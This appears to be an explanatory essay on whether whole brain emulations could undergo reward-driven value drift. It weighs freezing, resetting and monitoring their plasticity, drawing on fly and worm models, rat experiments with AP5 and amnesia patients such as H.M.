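# Freezing, resetting and monitoring learning in emulated minds

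## How learning could change what an emulated person wants

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and act as its owner would. Nobody has yet emulated a human being. People who hope to do so expect the emulation to keep the original's knowledge, memories and values, and to run as software that others could store, copy and put to work. But a working brain also learns, partly from reward. An emulated person who spent months in a new job, rewarded for unfamiliar things, could end up wanting things the original never wanted. Several safeguards, such as switching off learning, might limit that change, but each would also take something away from the emulated person. How much each safeguard protects and how much it takes away depend on how experience changes a brain and how much of that process an emulation would inherit.

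### Emulations and saved states

The basic procedure, as Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it, is to scan one brain's structure in detail and build from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They separate emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their notation a system has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I by a rule f and yields outputs O by a rule g:

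x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if both systems have the same update rule, f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

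A saved state is a complete copy of x at one moment. It holds the voltage of every modelled neuron, which connections exist and how strong each one is, and the level of any chemical signals the model tracks. It also has to include the condition of the simulated body and surroundings. The rule f is stored in the program, not in the saved state, so an old saved state loaded into a new version of the program with a different f would develop differently from then on.

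The files would be large but manageable. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a model of a mouse brain, or one to two terabytes in total. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, assuming a human neuron needs no more storage than a mouse's.

Because the state is a list of numbers, an operator can copy it exactly, halt the program between two steps and start it again next year. None of this is possible with a brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved, and mapping the wiring means killing the animal, fixing the brain chemically and slicing it. An operator can also rerun an emulation, and it will do the same things again if the saved state, the inputs and the random numbers are the same and the arithmetic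 repeats exactly. With different random noise it will behave differently, but this still meets Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, which requires only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Two copies started from the same saved state are therefore identical for an instant, and after that each learns from its own experience.

### Signals, plasticity and their timescales

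Some parts of an emulated brain change quickly and others slowly, and the safeguards depend on telling them apart. A neuron fires when its combined input crosses a threshold, and the signal reaches other neurons within milliseconds. This doesn't require any change in the connections between neurons. Plasticity is the change in those connections that this activity causes, and it occurs on several timescales.

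| Process | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Voltages, and the chemicals neurons release at their connections | Milliseconds |
| Short-term plasticity | How strongly a connection responds just after use | Milliseconds to seconds or minutes |
| Long-term plasticity: strength | The standing strength of a connection | Hours to years |
| Long-term plasticity: growth and loss | Which neurons connect to which | Days to years |

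A remark heard a moment ago can persist in ongoing activity and short-term plasticity. Remembering it next week requires a change to something listed in the lower half of the table, and so does any lasting shift in what the listener wants.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on a similar scale. In the lowest grade, the network never changes. Models in the next grade have limited plasticity, such as short-term plasticity. In the grade above that, connections strengthen or weaken according to the timing of spikes in the two neurons they join. Models in the top grade also grow and prune connections. They separately grade the timespan over which a model can learn as none, seconds, days or years.

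In living tissue these processes share molecules and overlap, but in a program someone has to write each of them into f, and can leave one out or gate it while the rest keep running. Freezing learning might therefore be a setting in an emulation, though it would be a drastic operation on a living brain.

### A rule for learning from reward

A compact rule, known to computer scientists as temporal-difference learning, describes how reward could do its teaching. For each situation s the learner keeps a number V(s), its current estimate of how much reward will follow from there. It then moves to a new situation s′, receives a reward r (possibly zero) and works out how far off its estimate was:

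δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The reward prediction error, δ, is the reward received minus the reward expected, where the reward received includes the future reward the learner expects from its new situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less. The learning rate α sets how much of each error goes into the correction. Neuroscientists became interested in the rule because the firing of dopamine neurons in animals resembles δ, and some have since recorded dopamine in people.

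Suppose a light comes on and a reward of 1 follows, with nothing of value afterwards. The light starts with a value of 0, and α is 0.1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the value rises to 0.1. On the second, the learner expects 0.1 and gets 1, so the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. Each trial removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after ten trials the value is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and the same reward now produces an error of about 0.35.

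Now a tone comes before the light. No reward comes between the two, so r is 0, but the learner moves from a situation worth nothing to one worth 0.65. With γ at 0.9, the error is about 0.59, and the tone gains a value of about 0.06 on its first appearance. Value has spread backwards from the light to the tone, which never itself delivered a reward. In a brain, these values are most likely stored in the strength of connections onto the striatum, a deep region that helps to select actions. If so, this kind of learning is long-term plasticity.

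### How a means might become an end

Suppose an emulated accountant audits files and cares about getting the figures right, and a reviewer approves or rejects each file. At first the accountant values approval only as a sign that the figures are correct. But the reviewer responds to every file within minutes, while a wrong figure comes to light months later or never. On the rule above, approval and whatever tends to precede it will gain value with each approved file, such as a tidy layout, a reassuring conclusion, or perhaps an awkward finding left in a footnote. Accuracy gains value only on the rare occasions when somebody checks the figures. After enough files, the accountant might want approval for its own sake and keep seeking it even where it plainly has nothing to do with the figures.

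The rule alone does not turn a means into an end. If approval stops leading to anything good, every further trial produces a negative error, and its value falls as steadily as it rose. Ten unrewarded trials take it from 0.65 to about 0.23. For approval to become an end, something else must keep its value from falling. The old payoff might never stop entirely, the person might never be able to notice that it had, or approval might have become rewarding in its own right, so that it now supplies r where it used only to predict it. Besides, V is a prediction that steers choice, and people can feel a pull towards something and still disown it, as many smokers do. A high V for approval would therefore not by itself show that the accountant had come to care about approval in the fuller sense.

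All this is a hypothesis. It assumes that an emulated brain would learn from reward in roughly this way, that the learned values would outlast their original reasons, and that the person's considered aims would change to match. No human emulation exists to test this on. Ordinary life is only loosely comparable. Many people work for pay and praise for forty years and keep their values more or less intact, but they also go home in the evening to people who knew them before. An emulation might live entirely inside its job, with an employer who controls both its rewards and whom it spends time with. The possibility is therefore worth taking seriously, though not as a forecast.

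### What counts as value drift

Value drift is gradual change in what an emulation wants or cares about, whether or not anyone intended it. Several other changes resemble it. For example, a man who hears that his bakery has closed walks to another one. In the notation above, V has fallen for the first street and risen for the second, but he still wants bread as he did before. A change in learned value is therefore poor evidence of drift on its own. A better test is to remove the emulation's reason for wanting something and see whether it still wants it. If the accountant learns that the reviewer approves files at random and still works for the approval, the case for drift is much stronger.

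Mental breakdown differs from these changes because confusion or delusion can make someone's conduct unrecognisable without changing their underlying aims. Emulations might also break down because their programmers got the plasticity rules slightly wrong. An emulation that behaved perfectly at first could then, over weeks of faulty learning, enter states that no biological brain reaches. To an observer, the early stages might look just like drift.

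The hardest distinction is between drift and a considered change of mind. Someone who reads about animal pain, argues it over with friends and gives up meat has changed what she cares about, perhaps over several months. This differs from drift because her reasons came before the change, and she would stand by it if she learned exactly how it had happened. If reward has changed what someone wants, she can also offer reasons, but she may have found them afterwards, so asking her will not always show which kind of change occurred. A safeguard that acts on connections cannot distinguish the two either, because both depend on long-term plasticity.

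There are four such safeguards. Freezing means running the emulation with some or all of its long-term plasticity switched off, which sets α to 0 in the rule for the affected connections. Resetting means stopping the emulation and continuing from an earlier saved state, so it loses everything it has learned since, good and bad. Operators can also start a short-lived copy from a saved state for one task, then delete, store or retire it. If the copy encounters the light only three times, the light's value never passes 0.27. Monitoring means letting the emulation learn as usual while recording activity in its reward circuits for signs that its goals are shifting.

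### Worm and fly models in 2026

Existing brain models are of small animals, and most run with fixed connections. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The living worm learns. For example, it moves more readily towards odours it has encountered with food and avoids temperatures it associates with harm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but learning is still a goal, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, combines simple sensing with a realistic zigzag crawl, but its connection strengths stay fixed throughout. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, far short of the hours over which long-term plasticity matters.

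The gap has practical causes. A wiring diagram is made from dead tissue and shows a single moment, and recordings from live animals mostly last minutes to hours, so neither gives much evidence of how connections change over days. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that includes dopamine. Adding a plasticity rule to such a model would not give it reward learning, because it would have no signal to carry δ.

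Brain emulation has gone furthest with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly brain with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each of its "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons adds up its input, slowly loses charge and fires at a threshold. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron has the same parameters, and that each connection's strength is the number of contacts between the two neurons, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by one constant that the modellers found by trial and error. The true strength and delay of each connection are unknown. Even so, the model predicted which neurons respond to the taste of sugar and identified circuits for feeding and grooming.

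On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a larger map in *A connectomics milestone*, a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which earlier models lacked. Within days, people had the virtual brain playing video games. The creator of one of these demonstrations told Mineault that the virtual brain had been overtrained on a single music track and barely used its eyes.

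Other projects did alter the connection strengths, but with an outside training procedure that adjusts them until the fly performs. This differs from a fly learning through its own plasticity as it acts.

Success with fixed connections in flies may also carry over poorly to people. Wiring varies little from one fly to another and accounts for most of how a fly's brain functions, but Mineault notes that much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning.

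### The dispute over the uploaded fly

On 8 March 2026, Andregg (2026), the head of the start-up Eon Systems, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his company considered a model joining the Shiu brain to a simulated body "a real uploaded animal". He claimed 91% "behavior accuracy" but did not define the measure. He also conceded that the model had no plasticity rules and could not form long-term memories.

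Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed two days later, is much more cautious. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body, and passes it to controllers that can already produce walking and grooming. Eon's engineers chose some of these links by hand, and the visual activity on display had little influence on the fly's behavior. Plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

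Critics first objected to the division of labour. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that an upload should carry the memories or connection strengths of one individual, and that a model without them is generic. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, who says he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

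Andregg replied, in remarks to The Verge, that uploading comes in levels and is not binary. This has some merit, since the wiring came from a real fly and carries information about what the neurons do. But *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that, by this standard, the Shiu model was already a partial upload before Eon worked with it, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring.

An experiment later that year strengthened the critics' case. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They randomly connected the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The simulated body walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Reviewers at the journal eLife judged the evidence for the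 basic claim solid, but asked for more analysis and a fuller account of the methods. The experiment shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful brain model, and the critics are right that Eon's video does not justify the word "upload". It does not show that Eon's brain model contributes nothing, because Eon's set-up differs in reading out particular neurons with known roles.

Eon's emulated fly has no plasticity, because nobody has yet given it rules for learning. However long it forages, its neural connections stay frozen, so it can't show whether reward would cause value drift by changing what an emulated animal seeks.

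## Choosing which kinds of plasticity to switch off

Unlike Eon's fly, a human emulation might be able to learn, and its operator would then have to choose which kinds of plasticity, if any, to switch off. A brain learns in many places, at several speeds and by more than one rule, so switching off one kind of learning can leave the others running. It is unclear who first proposed freezing as a safeguard against value drift. People who build brain models mostly leave plasticity out because they don't know how to include it, but some of the results are the same.

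### A gate on the learning rule

The rule for learning from reward gave each situation a single value. In a brain, that value would be spread over many connections, each of which has to change by itself. Neuroscientists often describe this with a three-factor rule. With a gate added for the operator, it is:

Δw = g·η·e·δ

Here Δw is the change in the strength, w, of one connection, and η is the learning rate, as α was before. The eligibility trace, e, rises when the neurons on both sides of the connection have just been active and fades soon afterwards. It marks the connections that could have contributed to what just happened. Dopamine carries the reward prediction error, δ. The three factors are the activity of the first neuron, the activity of the second, and δ. The gate, g, is 1 for normal learning and 0 for none, and the operator can set a separate g for each region and timescale.

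Suppose the reviewer approves one of the emulated accountant's files, a mild surprise with δ at 0.5. A connection that was active while the accountant tidied the layout has an e of 0.8, and η is 0.1. With the gate open, that connection strengthens by 0.04, while a connection that was silent has an e of 0 and does not change. With the gate shut, neither connection changes, though the dopamine neurons still fire and the accountant may still feel pleased.

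Setting g between 0 and 1 mostly delays learning rather than preventing it. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten rewards took the value of the light from 0 to about 0.65. A g of 0.1 cuts the rate to 0.01, and the light then reaches the same value after about 105 rewards. For an accountant who files a hundred reports a week and is rewarded for each one, the delay is about a week.

The formula also omits a good deal of learning that doesn't depend on reward. Zanichelli and colleagues describe spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection strengthens if the first neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the second and weakens if the order is reversed. This rule doesn't include δ. The growth and loss of connections would need a gate too, as would slow changes in how readily a neuron fires, which aren't changes in a connection. Setting only the g in this formula to zero would therefore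 not freeze the emulation.

### Four settings

| What the operator switches off | Learning that stops | What continues | Main route to drift left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plasticity | All of it, including the briefest | Signalling, old memories, old habits | Mood, persistent activity, outside instructions |
| Long-term plasticity only | New lasting memories, skills, habits and tastes | All the above, plus short-term plasticity | The same, with notes more effective because the emulation can follow them |
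| Dopamine-dependent plasticity in the striatum | New reward-driven habits and pulls | New facts, memories of events, changes of opinion | Persuasion, and reward learning elsewhere in the brain |
| Plasticity in the hippocampus | Most new memories of events and places | Reward learning, habits, slow learning in the cortex | Reward learning itself |

These entries are predictions from what neuroscientists think each region does. Nobody has tried any of the settings on an emulated person.

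The first two settings block the same kinds of long-term learning but differ in how well the emulation can think. With all plasticity off, it could still recognise its mother and speak its native language, because those abilities rest on existing connections. It is doubtful that it could follow a sentence to the end, though it probably could with short-term plasticity on.

Freezing only the striatum is the most limited option for someone who thinks reward is the main danger. The accountant still learns colleagues' names, remembers yesterday's files and masters a new tax rule, but the pull towards approval can't grow or shrink by the route described earlier. If the reviewer starts approving files at random, the disappointments still produce negative errors, but these no longer weaken an old taste for praise. Dopamine also reaches other regions, including the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex,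 where emotional associations and plans could go on changing. The accountant can also still remember that approval led to good things and deliberately decide to care about it.

Freezing only the hippocampus is a poor safeguard against drift. It would stop the accountant from remembering the reviewer, but the accountant could still become attached to the reviewer's approval. The accountant might then feel the attachment without knowing how it arose, and so lose the best means of questioning it. Cases of amnesia suggest that people can form attachments this way without remembering what caused them.

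Of the four options, switching off long-term plasticity and leaving short-term plasticity on gives the most protection to an emulation that still has to be useful. It is also the most limiting option after a total freeze, since the emulation can't get better at its job.

### Why short-term plasticity probably has to stay on

Someone who looks up a phone number and walks across the room to dial it is using working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate a few items briefly. Neuroscientists long thought that neurons did this by firing continuously, each group keeping itself going through its own connections. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo and colleagues proposed that the connections could hold the item while the neurons stayed mostly quiet. Their model, which *The synaptic correlates of serial position effects in sequential working memory* sets out, gives each connection two quickly changing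 quantities. In their usual form the equations are:

du/dt = −u/τf + U(1 − u)r

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τd − u·x·r

The sending neuron fires at rate r. Each spike lets calcium into the end of the neuron, which raises u, the probability that it releases its chemical transmitter. This rise is called facilitation, and U sets its size. Each spike also uses up transmitter, which lowers x, the fraction still available, and this is called depression. The connection's effective strength is w·u·x, where w is its standing strength. After a burst of firing, u falls back over a time τf and x recovers over a time τd. If τf is much longer than τd, the connection is stronger than usual for a while after the burst. A weak general input will then make the group that fired last fire again, which raises u again. Because w never changes, a frozen emulation could do all of this.

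The store lasts only seconds. With a τf of 1.5 seconds and no further firing, u falls to 37 percent of its peak after 1.5 seconds and to about 2 percent after six. Short-term plasticity therefore can't accumulate into value drift by itself, so leaving it on adds little risk.

It is less certain how much working memory depends on short-term facilitation. Recordings have shown that firing during a delay can be intermittent or absent, and *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* takes this as a sign that something other than firing carries the information. This evidence is indirect, because neurons that weren't recorded might have been firing throughout the delay. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from models. Rolls, Dempere-Marco and Deco (2013), in *Holding Multiple Items in Short Term Memory*, kept nine memories active at once in a simulated patch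 of cortex with facilitation, and many fewer in the same network without it. Their network held memories through continuous firing, so facilitation helped even under the older account, in which working memory relies on such firing. The model of Taher, Torcini and Olmi (2020), in *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory*, can hold an item with or without continuous firing. In Barak and Tsodyks (2007), *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, the mixture of facilitation and depression changed how self-sustaining firing arose.

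An operator also has to decide where "short-term" ends. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, a later paper by Mongillo and Tsodyks, models a slower process called augmentation, which builds up and decays over several seconds. The model predicts that disrupting augmentation alone would impair memory for the order and timing of items but not for the items themselves. If an operator set the cutoff too short and switched off augmentation too, the emulation might remember the digits of a phone number but not their order. The model is conceptual and does not rest on specific recordings, so this prediction needs testing before anyone relies on it.

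There is another reason to leave short-term plasticity on, and it has nothing to do with memory. Switching it off means giving each connection one fixed strength, and no single number will do. Take U as 0.2, τf as 1.5 seconds and τd as 0.2 seconds. Under steady firing, the equations above give these values:

| Firing rate (spikes per second) | u | x | u·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
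| 10 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If the operator fixes u·x at 0.30, the connection has the correct strength at ten spikes per second but is more than three times too strong at fifty, because depression no longer limits fast firing. Removing depression everywhere at once could let activity grow out of control, perhaps into something like a seizure, and a frozen emulation is useless if it can't stay stable. The numbers here are illustrative, and the seizure is an inference.

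None of this requires new long-term changes. *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity* gives the usual view that working memory doesn't involve structural changes to the network. But it may well depend on changes made earlier. *Effective Visual Working Memory Capacity* explains that models based on continuous firing need groups of neurons whose connections to each other have already strengthened. An emulation would inherit such groups for every word and face its original knew well. A new colleague's face would have no group of its own, so a frozen emulation might have to hold it in working memory as a combination of familiar features, and might hold it badly.

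### What happened when experimenters blocked plasticity in rats

The drug AP5 is the closest thing to an off switch for plasticity in a living brain. It blocks NMDA receptors, which detect when two neurons are active together because they respond to the transmitter glutamate only if the receiving neuron is already excited. In much of the hippocampus, their response starts a lasting strengthening of the connection between the neurons, known as long-term potentiation. AP5 prevents this strengthening without detectably affecting ordinary signalling there.

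In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues infused AP5 continuously into the fluid-filled spaces of rats' brains and trained the rats to find an escape platform hidden under the surface of a pool. In the final test they measured how long each rat searched each quarter of the pool. The drug impaired learning of the platform's location but not learning to tell two sights apart, and it suppressed long-term potentiation in the living animals. The mirror-image form of the molecule, L-AP5, had no effect on behaviour. *Synaptic plasticity and learning* (Morris, 1989) reported five experiments in which AP5 again impaired spatial learning but not visual discrimination.

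In *N-methyl-d-aspartate receptors, learning and memory*, Morris, Steele and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether the drug impaired learning directly or just made the rats swim or see badly. In the first, rats received a 30-millimolar solution at half a microlitre an hour. They were worse than controls at learning a hidden place but not at swimming to a cue, which is hard to explain if they couldn't see or steer. Oxford University Press' *Experimental Panel 16.2* also describes how learning to avoid an unpleasant place itself changed connections in ways that resembled artificial potentiation, and left experimenters less room to potentiate the same connections afterwards.

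AP5 does not freeze learning completely. Bannerman, Good and colleagues (1995), in *Distinct components of spatial learning*, gave AP5 at the same concentration and flow rate, and found that the impairment almost disappeared when rats had trained in a different pool before receiving the drug. The rats could evidently still use what they had learned earlier, but they also learned a new location with their NMDA receptors blocked. Some researchers suspect that calcium entering through other channels can support this kind of learning. A program that sets every gate to zero would block that route too, so a full freeze would probably impair learning more than AP5 did in the rats.

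Old memories seem to survive, and may even last longer. When experimenters strengthened a pathway into the hippocampus of freely moving rats and then gave them CPP, a related blocker, the strengthening decayed less than usual. In a separate test, rats given CPP retained spatial memories better. Some forgetting is therefore an active process that needs plasticity. A frozen emulation should keep its original's knowledge and grudges, possibly better than the original would have.

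The visual task matters most for choosing settings, because animals that had trouble learning where to go had none learning which visual cue to choose. An operator who blocks one kind of learning and watches only for that kind could easily miss the other. The experiment is only a rough stand-in for freezing the hippocampus, though, since the drug spread well beyond it.

### What a freeze leaves running

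A frozen emulation's connections stay the same, but its voltages, chemical levels and simulated body keep changing. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the argument that a body's hormones and metabolites constantly alter the brain's state and the person's experience. If the simulated body produces stress hormones, a frozen accountant could be short-tempered for a week even with every kind of plasticity switched off. Chemistry can also change how well someone thinks. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant of its gene is associated with better working memory.

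Persistent activity is a less familiar problem. A network with fixed connections can have several self-sustaining firing patterns, and past events determine which one it is in. Working memory may use such patterns for a few seconds, but mathematically they could last indefinitely. A frozen emulation could conceivably settle into a gloomy or obsessive pattern and stay there until something disturbed it. The operator could clear the pattern by reloading the saved voltages and chemical levels, but this would also interrupt the emulation's train of thought.

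Words from outside are the easiest way for a frozen emulation's behavior to change. Suppose the accountant, unable to remember last week, keeps a notebook and writes down that the reviewer dislikes long explanations and that files with no awkward findings go through faster. After a year there are a thousand such entries, and the accountant reads them every morning. An operator who compared every connection in the accountant's brain with the original scan would find no difference, yet the accountant's conduct has drifted. Whether the accountant's values have drifted too depends partly on where one thinks values are kept, but the distinction would matter little to an employer relying on the audits.

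An employer can also argue with a frozen emulation directly, and here freezing may do harm. A person who remembered earlier attempts to persuade them would be on guard, but a frozen emulation forgets each failed argument. The employer can try new versions until one works, and keep that one.

### Recalibration and sleep

Neural activity in living brains keeps changing even when behaviour stays the same. *The Dynamics and Role of Representational Drift* (Grech, 2025), a student essay reviewing the experiments, describes how the neurons that respond to a given place or smell change over weeks. This is called representational drift, and it has nothing directly to do with values. Driscoll and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of mice as they ran through a virtual maze. Over days and weeks, some neurons stopped responding to their old locations and others began responding to them.

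Experience seems to drive much of this change. Khatib and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus while mice spent ten minutes on each of two tracks, then left the mice on the second track for another 180 minutes. When the recordings resumed, the code for the second track had changed more than the code for the first. Geva and colleagues followed mice for weeks as they visited one track every two days and another every four. The neurons' overall activity changed with elapsed time, while the places they responded to shifted with the number of visits.

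If the parts of a brain that read a shifting code have to keep adjusting to it, freezing only those parts could be harmful. In an emulation whose striatum alone is frozen, the cortex goes on reassigning its neurons while the striatum reads them through connections that no longer change. A pull the accountant learned towards one situation could end up attached to another. Turning off all long-term plasticity and holding each neuron's readiness to fire steady would presumably avoid this, because the code would stop shifting. The harm from selective freezing is an inference, and it may be too pessimistic. Grech describes work by Rule and colleagues suggesting that most random change happens in directions that leave the encoded information intact. But nobody knows how long a frozen striatum could go on reading an unfrozen cortex, and a busy emulation would be gathering the experience that drives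 the shift.

An emulation may also need to adjust to its surroundings. A person's learned movements fit the length and weight of their own limbs, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people worry these movements wouldn't work in a generic simulated body. The emulation might adapt, but that would require plasticity. An operator could let a new emulation learn to walk, speak and use its simulated eyes before freezing it. Its values could drift during that period, but it wouldn't have to be working yet, and the operator could keep its employer away from it. Any later change of body would raise the same problem.

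A frozen emulation may have less need for sleep, though this whole paragraph is inference. Sleep helps consolidate the day's memories and, on one theory, scales back connections that have strengthened during the day. A frozen brain would need neither. Sleep may also clear chemical waste, but an emulation accumulates waste only if a programmer has modelled it. The emulation would probably still get sleepy, because it copies the circuits and chemicals that produce tiredness, and these would build up pressure to sleep even if sleep had no use. The programmers might leave those chemicals out, much as Linssen and Koene suggest they might leave out the brain's limited supply of oxygen, or the operator might reset them each night. Removing tiredness from a human brain could have unforeseen effects, so letting the emulation sleep seems the safer default until someone has tested the alternative.

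### Leaving the learning rules out

Apart from any safety benefit, freezing is attractive because it spares builders the hardest part of the model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists among the unknowns the electrical properties of neurons, the effects of neuromodulators and, "perhaps most importantly", plasticity and learning rules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three of the difficulties. Simple rules that strengthen connections between co-active neurons lead to runaway growth unless modellers add something to stabilise them. Simple spike-timing rules fail to capture the effects of bursts and of firing frequency. Long-term changes unfold over hours to days through chains of molecular events that are very hard to watch in living tissue. Linssen and Koene add that these events include switching genes on and off and making new proteins. By comparison, experimenters can measure short-term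 plasticity in an afternoon by stimulating one neuron and recording from its neighbour.

Leaving out the learning rules also removes the risk that faulty ones could slowly make the emulation break down. The errors of a faulty learning rule build on one another, whereas a neuron that fires slightly too easily is off by the same amount every day. A frozen emulation would at least stay as good or bad as it was at the start.

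Sceptics reply that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Both hardware scenarios in Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates are frozen emulations. The simpler one uses basic neurons and connections without even short-term plasticity, which is the first of the four settings in the table. The more detailed one includes short-term but not long-term plasticity, which is the second. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that such emulations could not form new memories, but they do not say that plausible behaviour would last only seconds or minutes.

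The sceptics' figure of seconds to minutes is reasonable for some purposes. Small errors in a model grow over time, and ZAPBench, one of the most advanced benchmarks in the field, tests predictions of only 30 seconds of activity in a larval zebrafish's brain. But an emulation can stop matching the original neuron by neuron and still act like the same person, just as the original would have had different thoughts on a noisier street. Seconds to minutes is also about how long a frozen emulation could keep hold of a train of thought without writing anything down. That would ruin a long negotiation but matter much less for translating a letter, where the text stays on the page. Nobody yet knows how long a frozen emulation would remain coherent. Linssen and Koene propose testing an emulated person on a wide range of skills, and similar tests could help find out. They would have to continue for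 days, because a ten-minute test couldn't show that a mood never lifts.

Builders who leave the learning rules out altogether, instead of gating them, also lose the option of turning learning back on when the job is over. Zanichelli and colleagues require full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, for even a minimal brain emulation, so a model without learning rules would not qualify. It could not adapt to a new body. It might also be stuck with errors from the scan, because it could not strengthen some connections to make up for missing ones, as a living brain sometimes can. Linssen and Koene note that reconstructions of a fly larva's brain appear to have missed some connections, and that similar omissions in a person could erase or distort memories.

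## Predicting what a mind without new memories can still do

A frozen emulation would keep what its original knew on the day of the scan but could add nothing lasting to it. People with anterograde amnesia, which can result from damage to the hippocampus or structures connected to it, live in roughly this condition. They forget new events within minutes but keep most older knowledge. They are the best available guide to how well a frozen emulation might think and work, but a less direct guide to value drift, because their brains keep most of their plasticity.

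### H.M.

The most famous of these patients is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville treated his severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Scientists at the time mostly thought memory was spread widely across the brain, according to *A little history goes a long way*. The psychologist Brenda Milner, who had tested 45 people with temporal lobe damage for her doctorate, examined H.M. two years after the operation.

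His IQ was 112, a little higher than before surgery. He spoke and understood English normally, and could hold a small amount of information for as long as he attended to it. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he kept it for about fifteen minutes by repeating it and doing sums with its digits. Soon after he turned to something else, he forgot both the number and the request. He didn't recognise people he had met since the operation, and had lost some memories from the years before it.

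H.M. could still learn certain skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which most people find awkward at first. His errors decreased over three days, though each day he believed the task was new to him. He later mounted cigarette lighters on display cards at a rehabilitation centre, but after months there he could not describe the job.

A frozen emulation should resemble H.M. in intelligence, language and the ability to remember a number by repeating it. Unlike him, it should not get better at mirror drawing, because his improvement lasted overnight and so must have depended on long-term plasticity outside the tissue Scoville removed.

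### Asking the same question again

H.M. lived with amnesia for 55 years, but transient global amnesia shows what happens when an otherwise healthy adult suddenly stops forming new memories and then starts again. Neurologists still don't know what causes the attacks, which usually affect people over fifty and last several hours, by definition less than a day. During an attack, the person stays alert, knows their own name and recognises their family. But they ask where they are or how they got there, hear the answer, and ask again a few minutes later, often in the same words. Afterwards they form memories normally, but they never remember most of the attack.

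The repetition makes sense from the person's point of view, because each time they have the same knowledge and see the same unfamiliar situation, so the same question occurs to them. Lasting amnesia can cause similar repetition. One stroke patient, S.N., repeats questions during testing, and another patient, D.A., often retells a story to the same listener almost word for word.

A frozen emulation would probably do this too, and it could waste a lot of time. Suppose the emulated accountant finds a payment that doesn't match its invoice, telephones the client and gets a good explanation. An hour later the accountant finds the same mismatch and telephones again. A note on the file would prevent the second call. Repetition in thinking is harder to prevent, because someone who forgets that an approach failed is likely to find it just as promising the next time. The emulation might also repeatedly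 discover that it is an emulation and be as upset each time as it was the first, which complicates any claim that it consents to being frozen.

### Normal intelligence and a missing half hour

Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, tested six adults with amnesia from various causes, all with IQs that were average or above. In one standard memory test, an examiner reads a short story aloud and asks the person to retell it, first immediately and then after about half an hour. A score at the 5th percentile means about 95 percent of comparable people do better.

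| Patient | Cause of amnesia | IQ | Story recalled at once | Story recalled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | Motorcycle accident | 99 | 5th percentile | Below 1st |
| D.A. | Encephalitis | 117 | 15th | Below 1st |
| L.D. | Epilepsy and surgery for it | 111 | 50th | Below 1st |
| B.L. | Electrocution and cardiac arrest | 92 | 25th | 8th to 13th |
| S.N. | Stroke | 114 | Below 1st | Below 1st |
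| D.G. | Cardiac arrest | 99 | Not reported | Not reported |

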